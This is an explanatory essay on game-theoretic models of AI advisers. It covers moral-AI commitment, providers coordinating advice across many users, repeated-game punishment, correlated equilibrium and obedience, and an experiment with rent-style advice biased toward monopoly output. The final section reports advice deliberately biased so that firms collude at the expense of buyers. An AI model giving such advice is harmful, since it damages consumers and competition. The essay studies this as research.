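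Letting people refuse to play could stop the erosion. If they can walk away after seeing an opponent's AI, and mutual cooperation is better than walking away, there is an equilibrium in which everybody uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anybody who doesn't, so both types earn 3. But in other equilibria selfish people still earn more, and the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium a population will reach.

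The short-run result requires only that others can recognise the AI and trust its restriction. Ao and Wu point to an emerging standard under which AI agents disclose their provider and version, though the standard doesn't certify how the agents will behave. The long-run result also requires human preferences to follow material success, and Ao and Wu offer no evidence on how quickly that would happen. If it took generations, the AI products would change many times first.

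### Providers that advise many players

The moral AI changes what other people expect of one user. A provider with many users could also coordinate its advice to change how those users treat one another. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, model a few providers whose users meet at random in many copies of the same game. Each provider maximises the total payoff of its own users, who always follow its advice. Everyone knows each provider's share of users, but nobody knows who advises the other side in a particular game.

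Shaki and colleagues prove that if each provider advises only one side, the outcomes are exactly the equilibria that the players could reach without advisers (the Nash equilibria of the original game). Suppose one provider advises only buyers and another only sellers. The first provider's clients never play against each other, and its instructions to them don't affect what sellers do. It can therefore do no better than tell each buyer to choose the best action against the sellers, as a well-informed buyer would do alone.

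#### The prisoner's dilemma with a large provider

A provider that advises both sides has to consider what its clients do to each other. In Shaki and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, both players get −2 if they cooperate and −4 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. Suppose a large provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and a small one advises the other 10%. If the small provider tells its clients to defect, the large one has these options:

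| Large provider's instructions | Average payoff of its clients |
|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3 |
| One role cooperates and the other defects | 0.9 × (−2.5) + 0.1 × (−4.5) = −2.7 |
| Everyone defects | −4 |

The large provider tells all its clients to cooperate because they mostly meet each other. The small provider's clients mostly meet these cooperators, so it tells them to defect, and they get 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. This is the only equilibrium. Both groups do better than the −4 they would get without advisers, but the small provider's clients do much better than the large provider's.

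The clients of the large provider therefore have a reason to switch. Shaki and colleagues hold the shares fixed and leave switching for future work. With these payoffs, the same instructions remain an equilibrium only while the large provider has at least 60% of the clients.

#### Games in which size helps

In a coordination game, clients of a larger provider have an advantage. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and those in the majority split 100 equally. With the same 90% and 10% shares, there is an equilibrium in which each provider picks 0 or 1 at random and tells all its clients to play it. If the providers pick the same number, everyone gets 33.3. If they pick different numbers, the large provider's clients are usually in the majority and get 36 on average, while the small provider's clients get 9.3. Across both cases, the large provider's clients average 34.7 and the small provider's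 21.3.

There is no general rule for how a provider's size affects its payoff per client. Shaki and colleagues also construct a game that rewards groups of exactly four players who choose the same action. In one equilibrium, a provider that advises four of the ten roles gets more per client than one that advises five, because the fifth client adds nothing to the winnings.

#### Repeated play

If the providers play the same game repeatedly, many more outcomes become possible. Shaki and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem, which applies to any average payoffs that the providers could jointly produce and that give each provider more than it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. If the providers care enough about the future, they can get as close as they like to these payoffs, using strategies from which no provider can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating.

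In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the two providers could sustain cooperation among all their clients, giving each client −2. The small provider would prefer its −0.4, but the large one could punish it by telling its own clients to defect, which would leave the small provider's clients with −4 at best. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, since repeating the one-shot equilibrium forever is also an equilibrium.

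With three or more providers, it is hard to tell which one to punish. Each provider sees how often people took each action but not who advised them, so if 1% too many people defect, any of several providers could be responsible. The proof solves this by putting one provider under review at a time and having it deviate occasionally, at secret random moments. If another provider also deviates at one of those moments, the total deviation is larger than the provider under review could have caused alone, so the others clear that provider and review the next. If deviations are too frequent to be only the agreed ones, the others punish the provider under review.

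### Whether clients would obey

All of these results assume that clients follow instructions. Game theory's standard test of whether they would want to is correlated equilibrium. A rule for making recommendations passes if no player can gain by disobeying, given what she can infer from her own recommendation about those the others received. Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* as their benchmark for advice that people will follow. They point out that a user may ignore advice that suits her preferences in isolation once she anticipates what others will do.

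Formally, let x(a) be the probability that the adviser recommends the combination of actions a. Write a_i for the action it recommends to player i and a_−i for those it recommends to everyone else. The rule passes the test if, for every player, every recommended action a_i and every alternative a_i′,

Σ x(a_i, a_−i) [u_i(a_i′, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might have been told.

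The large provider's advice in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test. A client who cooperates as instructed gets −2.3 on average. If she alone defects, she gets −0.4, the same as the small provider's clients. More generally, *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) notes that when one action is best whatever the others do, players will follow only a recommendation to take it. Repeating the game doesn't solve this problem, because the punishments in the folk theorem target providers, and one client among millions can defect without visibly changing the defection rate.

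In the coordination game, clients of both providers get more by following the advice than by doing the opposite, so they don't need to be obedient by nature to follow it. A client of the large provider gets 34.7 by obeying and would get 4.7 by doing the opposite. For a client of the small provider, the payoffs are 21.3 and 18.

#### Advice that improves on playing alone

A correlated equilibrium can also be better than anything players would reach without advice. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, in a version of the game of Chicken. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both go, each gets 0. An adviser picks one of three plans with equal probability: both yield, only the first driver goes, or only the second does. It then tells each driver only their own part.

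A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, so going gives 7 and yielding gives 6. A driver told to yield thinks it equally likely that the other will yield or go. Yielding gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, while going gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. Without advice, they would get 4.67 each in the equilibrium where both choose at random, or an average of 4.5 between them if one always goes and the other always yields.

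Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, gave people private recommendations in a game of Chicken. Participants followed the recommendations only if these both formed a correlated equilibrium and paid better than the Nash equilibria available without advice.

People may ignore advice partly because they doubt that others will follow theirs. In the experiment reported in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, participants were reluctant to follow some recommendations when playing against each other, but followed them when playing robots that always obeyed, even if another person received the robot's earnings. The paper concludes that uncertainty about what others would do, not concern for other people's payoffs, had held participants back. If so, people may follow AI advice more readily when they know that others rely on it too.

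#### The case for assuming obedience

Shaki and colleagues defend their assumption with evidence that people often follow AI advice against their own judgment. They cite a study in which participants agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases. But someone who accepts a wrong answer usually doesn't know it is wrong, whereas a client told to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma can see from the payoffs that she would gain by defecting. The assumption is more plausible for clients who can't see the payoffs, and for software agents that carry out instructions without examining them. The assumption is also close to the moral AI, which makes cooperation possible by removing the choice to disobey.

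A provider could instead learn which advice people are willing to follow. Alanqary and colleagues study an adviser that doesn't know the players' payoffs and sees only whether they follow its recommendations. Their algorithm finds recommendations that players have little reason to disobey. The players' total incentive to deviate grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. But the bound also grows with the number of possible combinations of actions, which is over a million for 20 players with two choices each.

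### An experiment with advice biased towards monopoly

Advice that departs from each user's individual interest can benefit all the users at the expense of people outside the group. Rental software may be an example. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its rent recommendations to landlords, based partly on competitors' data, reduced competition. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, tested whether biased advice has such an effect when people make the final decisions.

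In the main experiment, 129 people played in groups of three for 25 rounds. Each ran a firm and chose how much to produce. Participants chose prices only in a pilot study. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 24.75 units and earns about 613 per round. If the three acted as a monopoly, each would produce 16.5 units and earn about 817.

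An algorithm calculated each firm's most profitable output if its rivals repeated their previous quantities, then added random noise. One set of groups received this as individual advice. Another received shared advice, the average of the three firms' recommendations. A third received individual advice lowered by 8.25 units, the difference between the equilibrium and monopoly quantities. The remaining groups received no advice. Participants knew whether their advice was individual or shared, but not whether it was biased.

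The biased advice reduced output and raised profits. These are the estimated differences in the last round between people who received it and everybody else:

| Compared with | Units produced per person | Profit per person |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | −6.1 | +265 |
| Shared unbiased advice | −5.9 | +252 |
| Individual unbiased advice | −3.4 | +109 (not significant) |

The last row is the best test of the bias, because its two conditions differ only in that. The difference in output is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The comparison with no advice partly reflects a rise in output among groups without an adviser, which ended up producing more than the equilibrium quantity.

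By the end, people with biased advice were producing about 21.5 units each, which Rebholz and colleagues note is well above the monopoly quantity of 16.5. But the advice would not have kept the firms at 16.5. If all three had been producing that amount, each firm's most profitable output would have been 33 units, and the biased algorithm would have recommended 24.75. Its recommendations are stable only when every firm produces about 20.6 units, which is close to participants' actual output.

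Even there, following the advice is not a correlated equilibrium in a single round. If the other two firms each produced 20.6 units, a firm would earn about 766 by doing the same and 834 by producing 28.9. Participants may have kept their output low because they didn't know that the advice was biased, or because they could see over repeated rounds that low output was profitable. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Participants' choices also didn't move closer to the biased advice over time, so it isn't clear how literally they were following it.

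With unbiased advice, people moved towards their individual recommendations over the 25 rounds but not towards shared ones. Individual advice was better suited to each firm, but people may also have valued it more just because of its label.

Rebholz and colleagues lacked the resources to test advice that was both shared and biased, the combination closest to the allegations against RealPage. They cite an earlier experiment by Hunold and Werner in which shared price recommendations could help sellers collude. In the experiment by Rebholz and colleagues, separate recommendations with the same bias raised the price to about 35, compared with 25.75 in equilibrium, which suggests that sellers may not need to see the same number for prices to rise.
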